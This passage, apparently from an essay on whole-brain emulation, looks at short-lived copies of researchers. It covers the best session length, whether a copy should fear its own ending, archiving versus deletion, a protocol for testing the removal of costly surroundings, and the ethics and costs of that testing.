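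Longer sessions waste less time on reading notes, but give fatigue and dull surroundings longer to do damage. If reading in takes *s* hours and productivity falls by a fraction *k* for every hour worked, a session of *T* hours loses roughly

*s*/*T* + *kT*/2

of its potential output. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*s*/*k*). With half an hour of reading and a decline of 2% an hour, the best session lasts about seven hours and loses 14%. With two hours of reading, it lasts 14 hours and loses 28%. These values are invented, but they show why short-lived copies suit tasks that a person can pick up quickly.

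The operator can avoid some of the reading by having the original do it before the save. A thousand copies that already know the whole argument could then each check one step of it. This doesn't help when each day's work depends on what the researcher understood the day before. In that case, the operator could run ten copies for a day, keep the one with the best idea, let it rest somewhere pleasant, and make the next ten from it. The new copies would inherit its learning, but also its memories of the bare office.

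### How a copy might see its own ending

Hanson thinks that emulations would see such an ending as a part of themselves that they "choose not to remember". In a passage reproduced on the web page *amnesia*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes something similar in people who take certain sleeping pills. They stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half. During that half-hour, the person is psychologically continuous with their past but not with whoever wakes up in the morning. Few people who take such a pill are afraid of falling asleep, so perhaps the copy needn't be afraid of ending.

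The copy's situation is worse in some ways. The brain of the person who took the pill keeps working and later wakes up, but the copy's simulation stops permanently. The copy also loses a whole session, which may include the best idea it ever had. The original may be living happily elsewhere, but a copy could reasonably decide that the original's survival doesn't count as its own.

Asking the original beforehand helps, and Hanson expects emulations who can veto copying to feel more ownership of their existence. But the original's agreement doesn't guarantee that the copy will still agree at the end of the workday. If the operator had selected people for their willingness to accept the conditions, as Caplan predicted on Econlib, the copy's acceptance would also be weaker evidence that it is being treated well.

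Archiving is a gentler alternative, because someone could restart the copy later. A full emulation takes up a petabyte or more, but an archive might need to record only what has changed since the saved state. Hanson's other alternative, retiring the copy to run very slowly, would save little in the memo's design, because memory is the main cost.

A thousand copies that each spend eight bad hours in a bare office have 8,000 hours of bad experience between them, almost a year, even though the only memory left afterward is of the good morning before those hours began. If those hours matter morally, they still count when no one remembers them, and the forgetting may make them harder to stop. The legal scholar Adam Kolber, writing about drugs that dull memories, points out that an assault victim who erased the memory of the crime might hinder its prosecution. An operator who ends every copy likewise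 destroys the witnesses. Archiving a random sample of copies, and letting an outside inspector restart and question them, would preserve some evidence.

### Removing one thing at a time

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing brain models against a "gold standard", the most detailed model available, to see how far a simpler one can depart from it before anyone notices an effect. An operator could test surroundings in the same way:

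1. Start with the richest body and world available, and confirm that the researcher is well and working normally.
2. Save that state and choose one thing to remove, beginning with whatever saves the most computing for the least expected harm.
3. Start two groups of copies from the saved state, one with the element and one without.
4. Give both groups the same research tasks, and have judges grade the results without knowing which group produced them.
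5. Track sleep, mood, memory and attention, and ask the copies whether they want to go on.
6. Leave the element out only if the losses stay within a limit set in advance. Otherwise restore it and try another.

Each new removal of an interface feature should be tested with the earlier removals that passed still in place, because several losses together can cause problems that none of them causes alone. A final trial should compare the finished design with the richest one and last as long as the intended stay, since an emulated researcher who does well in a plain office for eight hours may not do well there for eight years.

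Copies may hide their unhappiness, so the operator could also watch what they choose. For example, it could offer to restore a copy's window in exchange for ten extra minutes of work a day. If most copies accepted, the window would clearly matter to them, whatever they had written on a mood questionnaire.

A test that finds no harm is reassuring only if it was large enough to detect harm. If the operator wants to rule out a fall in output of more than 5%, and results on a single task have a standard deviation of half their average, the test needs about 1,240 copies in each group, or about 124 if each copy does ten independent tasks.

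The operator could afford this test with distilled researchers. At $2 an hour for each chip or card, running 250 copies for ten eight-hour days would cost at most $440,000. If the test succeeded, moving 1,000 distilled researchers from a convincing world to a plain office would save about $140 million a year, enough to recover the cost in little more than a day. With the memo's full emulation, running even 70 copies for one day would cost $22 million. Removing the entire interface, which uses nine cards, would save only about $158,000 per researcher a year, so recovering the cost would take about 140 researcher-years.

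The operator should write the stopping rules before the first copy starts, because they will have a financial incentive to explain away bad signs later. Any copy that asks to stop should leave the test at once. A copy's session should also end if it hallucinates, becomes confused or has a large fall in mood, even if it hasn't asked to stop.

Another rule could end the whole condition if three of the first ten copies ask to leave. If only one copy in 20 would have asked anyway, this rule would stop a harmless test about 1% of the time. If 40% would ask, roughly as in the army's dark cubicles, it would stop the test 83% of the time. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes. Frequent archives would let the operator find out when a problem began without putting another copy through the whole session.

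### Whether the test is acceptable

One objection to testing for harm this way is that the test itself harms people. A copy that becomes frightened or depressed has suffered, even if the operator then stops the session and restores the room.

Ordinary experiments deal with this through consent and the right to leave. Flöter and colleagues' 15 participants signed a form and could withdraw at any time. If a researcher consented just before the save, every copy would remember consenting, which is better than relying on a form signed years earlier. The right to withdraw is harder to provide, because a copy that leaves needs somewhere to go, and the right is worth very little if using it means deletion.

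Keeping 250 distilled copies running in convincing surroundings after the test would cost about $48 million a year. An operator would more likely offer them a period of rest and then archiving, with a promise to restart them when computing became cheaper. The person being copied should decide whether that is enough before the copies start.

Full disclosure also makes the results harder to interpret, since Orne and Scheibe showed that alarming preparations can produce symptoms by themselves. The operator could honestly tell both groups that some part of their surroundings may be missing. Copies would notice a missing window at once, but they might not be able to tell whether the software was drawing the edges of their vision coarsely.

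The best reply to the objection is that some operators may use low-compute surroundings whether or not anyone tests them. A few hundred consenting copies, watched closely and free to stop, would face much less harm than thousands of researchers left for years in a design nobody had tested. Starting from rich surroundings also reduces the risk, because each step is a small change from conditions in which the person was doing well. Other operators could use the published results instead of repeating the test.

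This reply works only if someone will actually use the cheaper design and it saves a lot of money. An operator who pays $40,000 an hour to run the brain can't use this reply to justify the risk, because the convincing body and world add less than $20 to that.
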